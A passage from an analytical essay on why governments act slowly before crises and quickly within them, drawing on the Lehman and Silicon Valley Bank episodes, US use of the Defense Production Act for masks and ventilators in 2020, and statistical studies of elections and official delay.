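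The statute's wording supports him on the legal question. It required the Reserve Bank itself to be satisfied with the security, so the limit depended largely on the Fed's own tolerance for risk. Law professor Peter Conti-Brown, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…*, calls the idea of a statutory barrier "pure spin" and adds that courts had no obvious way to review a loan. Political scientist Philip Wallach, however, thinks the provision was vague and that officials had real reason to hesitate.

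Ball concludes that politics mattered more than law. Paulson, who had no legal authority over Fed loans, made the decision on Lehman, and the Fed's leaders deferred to him. He had been heavily criticized for earlier rescues and said, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." Ball also thinks that officials underestimated the damage. It is unclear from the AIG loan soon afterwards which reason counted, because by 16 September officials had seen markets react to Lehman's failure, AIG had different collateral, and critics could no longer accuse the government of never letting anyone fail. The AIG loan was still risky because its collateral included shares in private insurance companies whose value, Ball argues, might have been less than the loan.

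### March 2020 and March 2023

Congress tightened section 13(3) in 2010. The Fed may now use it to lend only through programmes open to a broad group of firms, only to solvent borrowers, and only with the Treasury secretary's approval. These limits did not slow the Fed much in the pandemic. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. The Fed announced two emergency programmes on 17 March and had announced six by 23 March. In the earlier crisis, money markets seized up in August 2007, but the Fed did not use section 13(3) until March 2008.

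Practice probably explains much of why the Fed moved faster in 2020 than in 2008. Several of the 2020 programmes reused names and designs from 2008, and the Fed's lawyers already knew how to write the terms. This supports the prediction that experienced agencies move faster. The Treasury also helped by sharing the losses and the political responsibility.

In March 2023 the Fed and other agencies acted faster still. The 1991 law normally makes the FDIC resolve a failed bank in the way that costs the insurance fund least. About 94 per cent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, and under that rule the uninsured depositors would have had to wait for part of their money. An exception for systemic risk allows the FDIC to protect such depositors if two-thirds of its board, two-thirds of the Fed's Board and the Treasury secretary, who must first consult the president, all agree. The bank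 closed on Friday 10 March, and by Sunday evening they had agreed to protect every depositor there and at Signature Bank.

That Sunday the Fed also opened a new programme under section 13(3) that lent to banks against government-backed securities at face value, although many were worth less on the market. The securities were very likely to pay in full eventually, and the Treasury put up $25 billion against losses. Even so, the Fed was interpreting the requirement for good security generously, after describing itself as bound by strict limits in the case of Lehman.

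### Slow before a crisis, fast within it

The table applies the earlier measure of delay to these cases.

| Case | Start of the clock | First substantial use of the power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive mortgages | Federal report, June 2000 | Broad rules, July 2008 | 8 years |
| Silicon Valley Bank's faults | Six findings, November 2021 | No enforcement action before it failed | 16 months, unfinished |
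| 1933 panic | Michigan's closure, 14 February | Bank holiday, 6 March | 20 days |
| Lehman Brothers | Run on the firm, week of 8 September 2008 | No rescue loan | 1 week, unfinished |
| AIG | Warning to the New York Fed, 12 September 2008 | Loan, 16 September | 4 days |
| Pandemic lending | Pandemic declared, 11 March 2020 | First programmes, 17 March | 6 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank's depositors | Run on the bank, 9 March 2023 | Guarantee, 12 March | 3 days |

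Some of the contrast comes from how delay is measured. In an acute crisis, it is measured from the start of the run, which leaves out earlier warnings about the same firm. But the difference between years and days is too large for this to explain all of it. The contrast also appears within a single case, since the table lists Silicon Valley Bank twice under the same Fed.

How quickly governments act depends heavily on the type of power. Before a crisis, a supervisor has to make an unwilling firm give up profits. In a panic, the firm asks for help and the government offers money, so almost nobody involved objects. Section 13(3), for example, authorizes emergency lending but doesn't compel firms to borrow. In war production, too, the government was quicker to pay firms than to command them. The 1933 bank holiday is an exception because it was an order. It met little resistance, probably because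 most governors had already closed their banks or limited withdrawals, and bankers facing a run were glad of the pause.

A run also ends disagreement about whether the danger is real. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners spent months gathering proof that the bank was badly managed, and the run on 9 March 2023 provided it in a day. Regulators then have a clear deadline, because they must act before the markets open on Monday. The deadline moves the decision to a few senior officials who can settle it by telephone, whereas an examiner's proposal to downgrade a bank may need the agreement of two institutions.

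A panic also changes which choice officials are blamed for. In ordinary times, an examiner may have to answer for punishing a sound bank but shares responsibility for waiting with many others. In a panic, an official who refuses help can expect to be named in the next day's newspapers. There are exceptions, as Hoover and Roosevelt could each blame the other, and Paulson expected more criticism for another bailout than for a bankruptcy.

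Ideology is a weaker general explanation for the delays. Bernanke was a Fed governor while the mortgage rules stayed narrow, and he was chairman when the Fed lent to AIG. Officials who had trusted markets to police themselves were willing to lend hundreds of billions of dollars when those markets failed.

### What testimony cannot settle

Even honest testimony is poor evidence of motive. By 2010 Bernanke had given his account of Lehman many times, and someone who repeats an explanation can come to remember a reason he only thought of later. The staff who told the Fed's reviewers that they had felt a change of culture were sincere, but they were also explaining why a bank had failed on their watch. Ball's case is strongest where he relies on records from before Lehman's bankruptcy.

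Witnesses also cannot say what would have happened if officials had acted, such as whether a memorandum in 2021 would have saved Silicon Valley Bank. Its managers had responded to earlier pressure partly by changing their assumptions until the measured risk looked smaller. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* acknowledges that even tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. Stronger oversight also has drawbacks that inquiries into failures seldom consider, such as reduced lending by sound banks.

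Inquiries also leave out cases where supervision worked. Supervisory letters are confidential, and nobody appoints a commission to study a bank that received one, sold its risky bonds and stayed open. The public record therefore contains few warnings that worked, which makes supervisors look slower than they are. Studying many banks, including those that survived, gives a better estimate of how often regulators delay, and cross-country research on bank closures and elections does this.

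## Masks and ventilators in the United States, 2020

Government contracts for masks record dates, prices and quantities, whereas bank supervision is mostly confidential. Auditors and reporters used these contracts to work out when American officials acted in the 2020 shortage and how much arrived. The contracts are weaker evidence of why officials waited, so any explanation has to rely mainly on what they said and did at the time.

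Hospitals were most afraid of running out of N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles) and ventilators (machines that help patients with failing lungs to breathe). The federal government kept some of both in its Strategic National Stockpile. In March the health department gave out most of the stockpile's protective equipment, while states and cities were still asking for millions more masks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported these findings in *Defense Production Act* (2020), an audit of how agencies used the act from 18 March to 30 September.

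### From the first warnings to the first order

Officials and intelligence agencies began warning the White House in mid-January that the outbreak in China could spread to the United States, according to The Week's *The federal government waited until mid-March to bulk-order coronavirus supplies, AP reports*. The Associated Press (2020) reviewed federal purchasing contracts and found that agencies largely waited until mid-March to order masks and ventilators in bulk.

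Officials had been discussing the Defense Production Act (DPA) for weeks by then. On 26 February the health and homeland security departments talked about invoking it for protective equipment, Carew and Hesson reported for Reuters. Two days later The Area News quoted Alex Azar, the health secretary, as saying, "That is an authority that we have, and we will use it." On 1 March he told Fox News that the administration was already using the act to put its orders first, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Warns More Cases 'Likely' As He Considers Restricting Travel*.

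Later records do not support his claim. GAO's audit starts on 18 March, so it could have missed an earlier order. But the White House had good reason to publicize any early use in its August 2020 report on the act, and the list in that report also starts on 18 March.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-January | Officials begin warning the White House |
| 29 January | The White House sets up a coronavirus task force |
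| 28 February | Azar says the department will use the act |
| 13 March | Trump declares a national emergency |
| 18 March | Trump invokes the act and gives Azar the power to issue rated orders and allocate medical supplies |
| 26 March | The health department places the earliest rated contract in GAO's audit, with 3M for N95 masks |
| 27 March | Trump tells Azar to make General Motors accept ventilator orders; Congress provides $1 billion for purchases under the act |
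| 2 April | Trump tells officials to acquire masks from 3M and to help six ventilator makers get parts |
| 7–14 April | The health department places seven rated ventilator contracts and announces one with General Motors |
| 10 April | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) restricts exports of masks and gloves |
| 15 April | The Pentagon pays for the first expansions of mask factories under the act |
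| 17 August | FEMA sets up a voluntary agreement among medical suppliers |

If the 3M contract of 26 March counts as the first use, the executive acted about ten weeks after the mid-January warnings, 27 days after Azar's promise and eight days after Trump's invocation. These figures could be off by some days, because GAO could not verify every award date. *From Shortages to Stockpiles*, by the law professor Baker, dates the first use for medical supplies to 8 April, when the health department first announced a rated contract.

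Critics at the time had reason to think the government was using the Defense Production Act less than it was, because the public saw only part of what the agencies did. In the spring, the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic* found just six public announcements of actions under the act. GAO later counted 25 rated contracts for medical supplies, but agencies had labelled only four of them as rated in the federal contracts database.

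During the ten weeks, the government was slow both to buy supplies and to compel companies to provide them. Until mid-March agencies mostly did not place even ordinary bulk orders, which needed no emergency law and which manufacturers would have welcomed. Neither dislike of compulsion nor lobbying against it can explain that. The head of the government's supply chain group told GAO that the pandemic had caught the government off guard. That is generous after two months of warnings, but officials probably did think for much of that time that they would not need so many masks. By 18 March hardly anyone disputed the shortage, and the argument was about whether to compel companies to fill it.

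### The administration's defence

The White House report describes Trump's use of the act as "measured and tactical". By this account, most companies volunteered and the government compelled only the few that held back. At least 830 distilleries and other alcohol producers made hand sanitiser, and Honeywell expanded a factory in Rhode Island to make millions more N95 masks. Peter Navarro, the trade adviser whom Trump later chose to coordinate use of the act, said that the government was getting what it needed "without putting the heavy hand of government down", as Michigan Public (2020) reported. He thought the threat of using the act gave the government enough leverage.

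A threat works only if companies think the government might carry it out, and in late March 2020 they had little reason to expect an order under the Defense Production Act. On 22 March Trump said the threat of using the act was working, but he also compared using it to nationalisation in Venezuela. Two days later Peter Gaynor, the head of FEMA, said he would use the act to obtain 60,000 virus test kits. Twelve hours later his agency said it had bought them on the private market without the act, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Shuns War Powers to Ramp Up Virus Supplies After Lobbying* (2020).

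The report's main examples of compulsion are General Motors and 3M. General Motors was already working on ventilators, and 3M on masks, when Trump signed the orders.

General Motors had been working with Ventec, a small firm in Washington state that made 25 to 30 ventilators a week. On 27 March the two companies announced that they would make up to 10,000 a month at a General Motors plant in Kokomo, Indiana, with the first deliveries in a couple of weeks. Trump had tweeted that morning about invoking the Defense Production Act, and he signed the order in the afternoon. When a reporter at his briefing asked why he had needed to do so after the companies' announcement, Trump replied, "It wasn't after. It was before," according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. Whichever came first, the companies must have started planning the factory, monthly output and delivery date before that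 day.

The order may still have affected the terms. Trump said he had expected 40,000 ventilators, that the number had fallen to 6,000, and that price had become a big obstacle. Navarro complained of several days of "roadblocks". On 8 April the health department announced a contract for 30,000 ventilators by the end of August at $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each. Baker credits General Motors and Ventec with agreeing to work at cost. He concludes that the government did not use the act to make either General Motors or 3M produce anything, though he is cautious because the negotiations were private. By the White House's account, General Motors began production within 17 days, which would have been very hard without the work it had already done.

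Trump's order on 3M probably changed more. 3M already had a $172.9 million rated contract from a week earlier and said it was doing all it could. But the order of 2 April also covered 3M's subsidiaries and affiliates, which brought its foreign factories into the negotiation. By August the company had imported 169 million N95 masks. All six of FEMA's rated contracts were with 3M, and FEMA reported 166.5 million masks delivered by 10 September. The two totals are so close that they probably cover mostly the same masks. If so, the best-documented mask deliveries under the act came from factories abroad.

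### What arrived

The table draws on GAO's audit, the White House report, a request by New York governor Andrew Cuomo, and figures Trump gave on 29 March, as transcribed by the American Presidency Project.

| | Ventilators | N95 and similar masks | Surgical masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | New York alone wanted 30,000 on 24 March | 2.7 million still unfilled on 4 September | 15.8 million still unfilled on 4 September |
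| Federal shipments by 29 March | 8,100 | 11.6 million | 26 million |
| Ordered under rated contracts by 30 September | 180,906 | 889 million | None |
| Delivered under those contracts | Most by 30 September | 166.5 million confirmed by 10 September | – |
| Expected in the stockpile at the end of September | 191,000 | About 150 million | 169 million |

The government got the ventilators it ordered, but late. Americans bought about 29,000 ventilators in a normal year, and the rated contracts alone were for six times that number. Under those contracts, General Motors, working with Ventec, and Ford, working with General Electric, were to make almost 80,000. But the health department expected only 41,000 ventilators from all its contracts by the end of May, and New York's first wave had peaked in April. Hospitals got through that wave mainly with the ventilators they already had and those from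 the stockpile.

The White House says that no American who needed a ventilator went without one. Trump had said on 27 March that Cuomo's ventilator estimate was probably too high, and he was right. The health department later cut two ventilator contracts because demand had fallen. The delay in ordering ventilators therefore seems to have done much less harm than people feared in March, but officials could not have known that while they waited.

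The mask record is worse. GAO could confirm delivery of less than a fifth of the N95 and similar masks ordered under rated contracts, partly because the health department did not provide delivery figures for its own orders. In September, FEMA did not expect the supply of medical N95 masks to catch up with demand until January 2021, a year after the first warnings. Nitrile gloves were also scarce, and requests for 149.3 million of them were unfilled.

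A priority rating puts the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders but does not add to the supply. To increase mask production, the government had to pay for machines and factory space, and adding that capacity took months. In mid-April the Pentagon paid 3M, Honeywell and O&M Halyard about $133 million for an extra 37.5 million N95 masks a month. 3M's extra production was due in June, Halyard's in September and Honeywell's in October.

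A rough calculation shows what the delay may have cost. If officials had signed those three deals on 28 February, the day of Azar's promise, and each had taken as long to produce masks, the country would have had about 58 million more masks by the autumn:

37.5 million a month × 47 days ÷ 30.4 days a month ≈ 58 million

Earlier deals would also have needed money. Congress had put only $64.4 million into the act's fund for that financial year before adding $1 billion on 27 March. The $64.4 million would not have covered all three deals, but the administration could have asked for more in February or found it elsewhere.

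### Did officials object to compulsion?

Trump's public argument was ideological. When a reporter asked on 22 March why he was not using the act even though governors were pleading for it, he answered, "we're a country not based on nationalizing our business" (American Presidency Project, *Remarks at a White House Coronavirus Task Force Press Briefing*, 2020). WUNC's *FACT CHECK* (2020) pointed out the next day that the act does not nationalise anything.

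He also argued on practical grounds that officials would not have known whom to call, whereas companies such as Hanes, the clothing maker, were phoning to offer masks. The argument had some merit, since the Commerce Department had assessed the health supply chain only once, in 2011. But officials could have used the act's survey power in February to find out who made masks and how many they could make.

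Trump's conduct does not fit a principled objection. Five days after the remark about nationalisation, he signed the order on General Motors. He said he had not gone into the talks "with a very favorable view" of the company, partly because it had closed a plant in Lordstown, Ohio. His administration's willingness to subsidise companies also counts against an ideological explanation. Before the pandemic, it had approved about 20 projects for financing under the act, mostly for defence supplies. Of the $1 billion that Congress provided in March 2020, the Pentagon planned to spend $687 million on aircraft, shipbuilding and other defence suppliers and only $213 million on medical supplies.

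### The Chamber of Commerce

The evidence for business power is unusually direct. The US Chamber of Commerce is the country's biggest business lobby, and its chief policy officer, Neil Bradley, confirmed to Bloomberg that it had lobbied the White House not to use the act. ProMarket reports that in a paper of 20 March the Chamber opposed compelling industry to make "massive changes to global production chains".

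Popular Information's *A deadly corporate lobbying campaign* quotes a New York Times report that the Chamber and the heads of major corporations had warned of red tape at a time when companies needed flexibility. Administration officials told the Times that these arguments had persuaded Trump, his son-in-law Jared Kushner and his chief economic adviser, Larry Kudlow. On 23 March a group of Democratic senators wrote to the Chamber, challenging it to say on whose behalf it was lobbying (Office of Senator Tammy Baldwin, 2020). Two days later they had received no reply.

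Trump may already have agreed with the lobbyists who, according to officials, persuaded him. Hospitals and doctors' associations, however, were asking for orders to compel companies. Trump signed the order on General Motors a week after the Chamber's paper. The lobbying probably lengthened the delay in compelling companies by days rather than weeks.

The US Chamber of Commerce may have had more influence on how the government used the Defense Production Act afterwards. According to Baker, the Chamber accepted that the act could be useful for "specific industrial bottlenecks" and price gouging. Officials later told GAO that the White House task force had favoured a "tailored" approach that would minimise disruption to private industry, which is close to what the Chamber had asked for. The government aimed its best-known orders at two companies and never tried to direct the whole mask industry.

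### Leaving it to the states

On 22 March, Trump described the federal government as "sort of a backup for the States" and said governors should get whatever supplies they could. Governors then bid against one another. Cuomo's office said sellers were asking $7.50 for face masks that normally cost 58 cents. Governors could not use the DPA themselves because, as Cuomo complained, only the federal government had that power.

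This pattern fits blame avoidance closely. The president invoked the Defense Production Act without issuing an order under it, and left the buying to people who could not issue one. He also remarked that the governors who complained were usually the ones with problems. In the days before he acted against General Motors, 16 state attorneys general, more than 100 former national security officials and several governors publicly called on him to use the act.

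A more innocent reading is that "backup" was standing policy, since Washington had designed the stockpile to help when state and local supplies ran out. The policy made sense when one state was in trouble at a time, but by mid-March many states were running short at once, and a president who kept to it was leaving them to compete for the same masks. The White House report also blames China for buying up the world's protective equipment and the Obama administration for failing to replenish the stockpile after the 2009 flu pandemic. Both complaints have some basis, though by 2020 Trump's administration had also had three years to refill the stockpile.

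### An inexperienced department

Rated orders were routine at the Pentagon, but at the health department only three of 20 contracting officers had experience with them, and nobody had formal training. No one had used the act for a public health emergency before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and COVID-19*. In 2008 GAO had recommended that departments consider putting ratings on emergency contracts in advance, but the health department had not done so because it could then buy what it needed on the open market. A 2019 pandemic exercise had also shown that officials were unsure how to use the act, and the department had not followed up on the exercise's recommendations before the pandemic.

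Yet once the White House wanted orders, these same people placed at least 13 rated contracts between 26 March and 20 April. The task force allowed itself one hour to object to urgent requests. Inexperience therefore explains little of the delay before the first contract.

Cecire (2025) writes in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization* that companies often failed to fill rated orders for protective equipment because they relied on suppliers in countries such as China that had temporarily banned exports. Officials also sent equipment to places that turned out not to need it. Better planning would have reduced these mistakes, but more experience with American contracts could not have lifted a foreign export ban.

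The slowest step was setting up the voluntary agreement among manufacturers and distributors. Trump delegated the authority for it on 27 March, and FEMA set it up, with the attorney general's approval, on 17 August. Because the agreement forced nobody to do anything, free-market principle and business lobbying are unlikely reasons for the delay. It probably took nearly five months because several departments had to agree on a procedure that few of their staff had used.

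There is little evidence of legal doubt in the record. Azar said in February that he had the authority. Baker does list some open legal questions, including how far the government's power to allocate goods in the civilian market extends. Officials mostly avoided that question by using rated contracts to fill the stockpile and then sending supplies from it to the states.

### Meat, vaccines and infant formula

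On 28 April 2020 Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to keep meat and poultry plants open after outbreaks among their workers. Some states had taken steps that closed large plants, so the companies had reason to welcome a federal order. Here too, as of June, Baker found no sign that the Agriculture Department had used its new power to allocate meat or had acted against any state's orders.

The government used the act more readily for vaccines, under the same president who had warned about nationalisation in March. The health department placed three rated contracts for syringes in May 2020, months before there was a vaccine. That month it also funded a project worth up to $138 million to produce 540 million prefilled injectors a year. Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine programme, later used the act for supplies ranging from raw ingredients to specialised machinery, according to Cecire,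 who considers it one of the act's clearest successes in the pandemic.

By then, health officials were working with the Pentagon, which had long experience of rated orders, and an Army general ran the programme's logistics. Officials knew months ahead what would be scarce. The vaccine makers also benefited, because a rating gave them priority for vials, filters and machines. The burden fell on less visible suppliers and on other customers who had to wait.

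President Biden's administration inherited these arrangements, along with much more money. According to GAO, Congress provided at least $11 billion in all for purchases under the act and related work. The health department set up a new branch to manage its use of the act. Government Executive's *Agencies Are Getting Better at Using the Defense Production Act* (December 2021) reported that Biden had pledged to keep using it to speed up production of virus tests as the omicron variant spread.

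Cecire also lists infant formula among the supplies disrupted in these years. In February 2022 the manufacturer Abbott recalled some of its formula and shut a large factory in Michigan, but Biden did not invoke the act until 18 May, three months later. Within four days the health department had given Abbott and another manufacturer, Reckitt, priority for ingredients and other supplies. In March 2020 the first rated order had come eight days after the act was invoked. Practice seems to have made officials quicker at writing orders, but the president still waited until empty shelves were national news. Some of that wait was reasonable, because other manufacturers were raising their output and might have filled the gap.

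## Statistical studies and experiments on official delay

Single episodes such as the infant formula shortage cannot show whether leaders usually wait for public alarm before acting. Researchers have instead studied more routine decisions, such as where a government sends flood aid or when a regulator closes a bank, because there are thousands of them to compare.

The comparisons are most convincing when the pressure on an official is unrelated to the severity of the danger. One example is an election date that the law fixed years earlier. If officials whose elections are soon behave differently from those whose elections are further off, the severity of the danger is unlikely to be the reason.

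### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) studied whether Americans reward presidents for protecting them from natural disasters. It matched federal spending and disaster damage in almost all of the country's 3,141 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county with itself in other years and adjusted for national swings, so lasting differences between counties do not affect the result.

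Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. The researchers estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. They detected no gain in votes from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. Yet a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle, and about $15 when they counted all future savings. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

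The $15 figure is uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average, so if governments pay for the most urgent projects first, the next project will save less.

Presidents gained votes from relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not from relief that met shared needs, such as clearing debris. The result may not apply to emergency orders, such as those for ventilators, because they don't pay individuals directly.

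Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. They also asked people whether they would re-elect an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The few real votes on disaster prevention are consistent with these results. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the 11 disaster-prevention referendums referred by state legislatures, a slightly higher rate than for legislature-referred measures in general.

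Both findings can be true. Survey respondents were told what the governor had spent, whereas few voters in a real election know how much went on flood defences. The survey votes were also hypothetical, so the 3.3 figure probably doesn't reliably predict how people vote. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters hear about relief because it follows a newsworthy disaster. They also cite a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Officials act on what they expect voters to think, so this mistake could discourage early action even where the public would have supported it.

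### Failing banks before elections

A government that closes a bank shortly before an election upsets depositors, borrowers and staff who are about to vote. Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, tested whether elections delay intervention in failing banks, using data from 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. About a quarter of the large private banks there failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its licence before an election than after one, even after controlling for the state of the economy and the condition of each bank.

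The pattern could arise even if politicians did not order the delay. Regulators may have waited on their own initiative until they knew who their next minister would be. Some governments can also choose when to hold an election, and may prefer a time when the banks look sound.

American governors cannot move their elections, which makes the United States a cleaner test. Liu and Ngo (2014) found that American banks were about 45 per cent less likely to fail in the year before a governor's election. If 20 banks in every thousand would normally fail in a year, about 11 would fail in the year before an election. The drop was twice as large in states where the governor also controlled both houses of the legislature. Such a governor may have more influence over state regulators, or fewer opponents who could expose a delay. Some of the drop may have causes other than delay, because state spending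 that rises before an election could keep weak borrowers afloat for a few months.

Elections cannot explain every slow regulator. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners, for example, did not have to face voters at all.

### Elections and pandemic restrictions

In *Electoral concerns reduce restrictive measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Massimo Pulejo and Pablo Querubín (2021) found that leaders who could run again imposed looser restrictions the closer they were to an election. The election date made no difference for leaders barred from running again by a term limit. The effect came mainly from measures that hurt the economy, such as closing workplaces. They measured strictness with an Oxford index that scores each government's restrictions from 0 to 100, averaged from the country's first case to 29 May 2020. They describe the work in an interview with Méndez Beck in *COVID-19 Governance Series*.

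The comparison with term-limited leaders is the best part of the design, because it separates the wish to be re-elected from other effects of an approaching election. But countries with term limits differ from those without them in other ways. For example, many have presidential systems.

To illustrate their estimate of about 17 points, the researchers compared Colombia, whose president could not run again and which averaged 76.5, with France, whose president could run again and which averaged 58.7. This is a poor example because France found its first cases in January 2020 and Colombia in March, so the French average includes several more weeks in which hardly any government had imposed a lockdown.

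Later studies have narrowed and partly contradicted this result. In *Elections and policies*, Grechyna (2024) studied countries that held elections between 2020 and 2022, controlling for cases, deaths and lasting differences between countries. Governments gradually eased restrictions before elections, but only in the first half of the pandemic. They eased rules on workplaces, gatherings and public events, which voters were most likely to feel, and did not significantly change economic support. The effect also depended on how democratic, competitive and rich the country was.

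Arija Prieto, Antonini and colleagues (2024), in *Political determinants of COVID-19 restrictions and vaccine rollouts*, found the opposite in the regions of Italy and Spain from June 2020 to July 2021. Regional leaders who could stand for re-election were 5.8 per cent more likely to tighten restrictions than those facing a term limit. Comparing regions within two countries avoids some of the problems of comparing Colombia with France, but the result may be specific to these two countries, which the first wave had hit badly.

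Theory does not settle the direction either. *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments' Policy Responses* assumes that voters punish governments for handling a crisis badly, and predicts that a government close to an election will respond more fully. An approaching election makes leaders care more about voters, but voters could be angrier about closed shops or about full hospitals. In spring 2020 many leaders probably feared anger about closed shops more, though voters in Italy and Spain had already seen full hospitals.

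*The Approach to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Georgia* reports that Georgia's government hesitated to bring back unpopular restrictions before the parliamentary election of 31 October 2020. The prime minister said in October that "the political process comes first", though the reason he gave was the importance of free elections. Some officials conceded that the campaign period had hurt efforts to contain the virus. An independent estimate attributed at least 100,000 extra cases and 1,250 extra deaths to the elections.

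Leaders who feared losing votes over the pandemic may have worried too much. Acharya, Gerring and Reeves (2021), in *Being close to an election does not make health more politically relevant*, reported survey experiments from India, Britain and the United States in which voters seldom punished or rewarded politicians for how they managed the pandemic. The researchers repeated the American survey three weeks before the 2020 election. Respondents were willing to blame the government for letting the virus spread, but their support for the incumbent barely moved.

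### Two supervisors for the same bank

The strongest evidence about regulators comes from a 1994 American law intended to reduce paperwork. Both state and federal supervisors had been examining many state-chartered banks. Under the law they took turns, usually every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that did not depend on the bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two supervisors treated the same bank from 1996 to 2010.

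Examiners give each bank an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. If state and federal supervisors applied the rules alike, each would make about half of the downgrades. Federal supervisors made 62 per cent of all downgrades, and 69 per cent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. They made only 45 per cent of the upgrades, so state supervisors partly reversed the federal downgrades. State and federal supervisors differed most on the rating of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

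While a federal rating was in force, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower profits, probably because the examiners had made them deal with problems they would otherwise have put off. Banks tidied their accounts somewhat before a federal examination, so the true difference between the supervisors is probably larger than the measured one.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked why state supervisors were more lenient. The main factor was local unemployment. State supervisors went easier on banks where jobs were scarce, the conditions in which weak banks most need attention. A shortage of money and skilled staff also contributed. The researchers found no support for corruption, including the theory that examiners go easy on banks that might hire them later. Lindblom's account of business power would predict this concern for jobs without corruption.

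Two findings count against defending the state supervisors' leniency as reasoned restraint, on the grounds that tough treatment of banks during a slump might reduce lending. Loan growth did not change under federal supervisors, and states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and costlier ones. But the comparison between states is weaker evidence than the comparison within a bank, because a poor local economy could cause both the leniency and the failures.

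The study also leaves out the most dangerous banks, because the rotation included only banks that had scored 1 or 2 at their last examination and excluded the largest banks. A rating is also a much milder step than a formal order. *Supervising Failing banks (2026)*, a set of presentation slides, uses the same rotation to study the financial crisis of 2007–2009. It assumes, rather than retests, that state examiners were more lenient, but it finds that banks identified as troubled early were more likely to receive close scrutiny throughout the crisis. A lenient examination at the start could therefore delay action for much longer than one cycle.

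### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

One possible reason waiting feels safer is what psychologists call omission bias, the tendency to judge people more harshly for causing harm by acting than for allowing the same harm by doing nothing. In early research, some parents preferred a child's risk of dying from flu to an equal or smaller risk of dying from the vaccine.

Critics doubted that this applied beyond vaccination. They argued that decisions about a child's life are unusual, that the questionnaires were confusing, and that the bias might appear only when people saw both versions of a story side by side. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) tested the last objection by repeating a classic 1991 experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom saw only one version of each story. In one story, a tennis player knows that the salad dressing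 contains something his opponent is allergic to. He recommends the dressing in one version, and in the other he says nothing while his opponent orders it.

Participants judged the player who spoke up as more immoral than the one who kept quiet, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, so the average person who read about the recommendation judged the player more harshly than about two-thirds of those who read about the silence did. But they expected the player who kept quiet to feel slightly more regret, the opposite of what earlier research on regret suggested.

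The replication record is encouraging but thin. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only this one attempt to repeat the 1991 study. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.45, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.77. It also found some signs that journals had favoured positive results, though the effect survived most corrections for this. The bias was stronger when people judged others than when they made decisions themselves. So an official may hesitate less because he is uneasy about acting than because he correctly expects others to criticise him for it.

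Passing an unpleasant task to someone else also reduces blame. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm (2021)* reports two successful replications of an experiment in which people preferred indirect harm to direct harm. The effect size was about 0.46, compared with 0.70 in the original. This fits Hood's point that delegation can protect a politician, although the experiments did not concern politicians.

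Unlike the tennis player, who wanted his opponent to suffer, an official who delays an order usually wants no one to suffer. Officials also have a duty to protect the public, and the combined analysis found signs that a person's responsibilities change how people judge their inaction. Political scientists have reported that citizens generally prefer governments to act in a crisis. Omission bias may therefore protect an official while a danger is still obscure, but much less once everyone can see it. The replications tested students and online volunteers, so they are direct evidence of how the public assigns blame, but only indirect evidence of how officials respond to the threat of it.

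### Which terms of the decision model the studies measure

None of these studies estimates any term in the decision model, but each is relevant to at least one: the loss from a disaster (L), the share of that loss that acting would avert (q), the cost of acting (C) or the blame for a false alarm (F).

| Evidence | Terms | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster spending and votes (Healy and Malhotra) | L, q | Damage cost the president's party few votes, and relief afterwards could win some back. |
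| Bank closures and elections (Brown and Dinç; Liu and Ngo) | C, L | Closing a bank costs more before a vote, and the cost of waiting may fall after it. |
| COVID-19 restrictions and elections | C, L | Elections raise both terms, so the result can go either way. |
| Two supervisors, one bank (Agarwal and colleagues) | C, q | Concern for local jobs raises C, and a lack of skilled staff lowers q. |
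| Omission bias | F, L | People blame harm from a mistaken order more than equal harm from waiting. |

Healy and Malhotra's result may not be a good guide to L. They found that counties with more damage turned slightly against the president's party, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. It roughly doubled when they counted only damage in the year before the election. If L were that small, officials would have little electoral reason to act early. In the model, cutting L from 100 to 20 raises the threshold for acting from 43 to 100 per cent. But voters may blame a president less for a hurricane than for a shortage he could have prevented.

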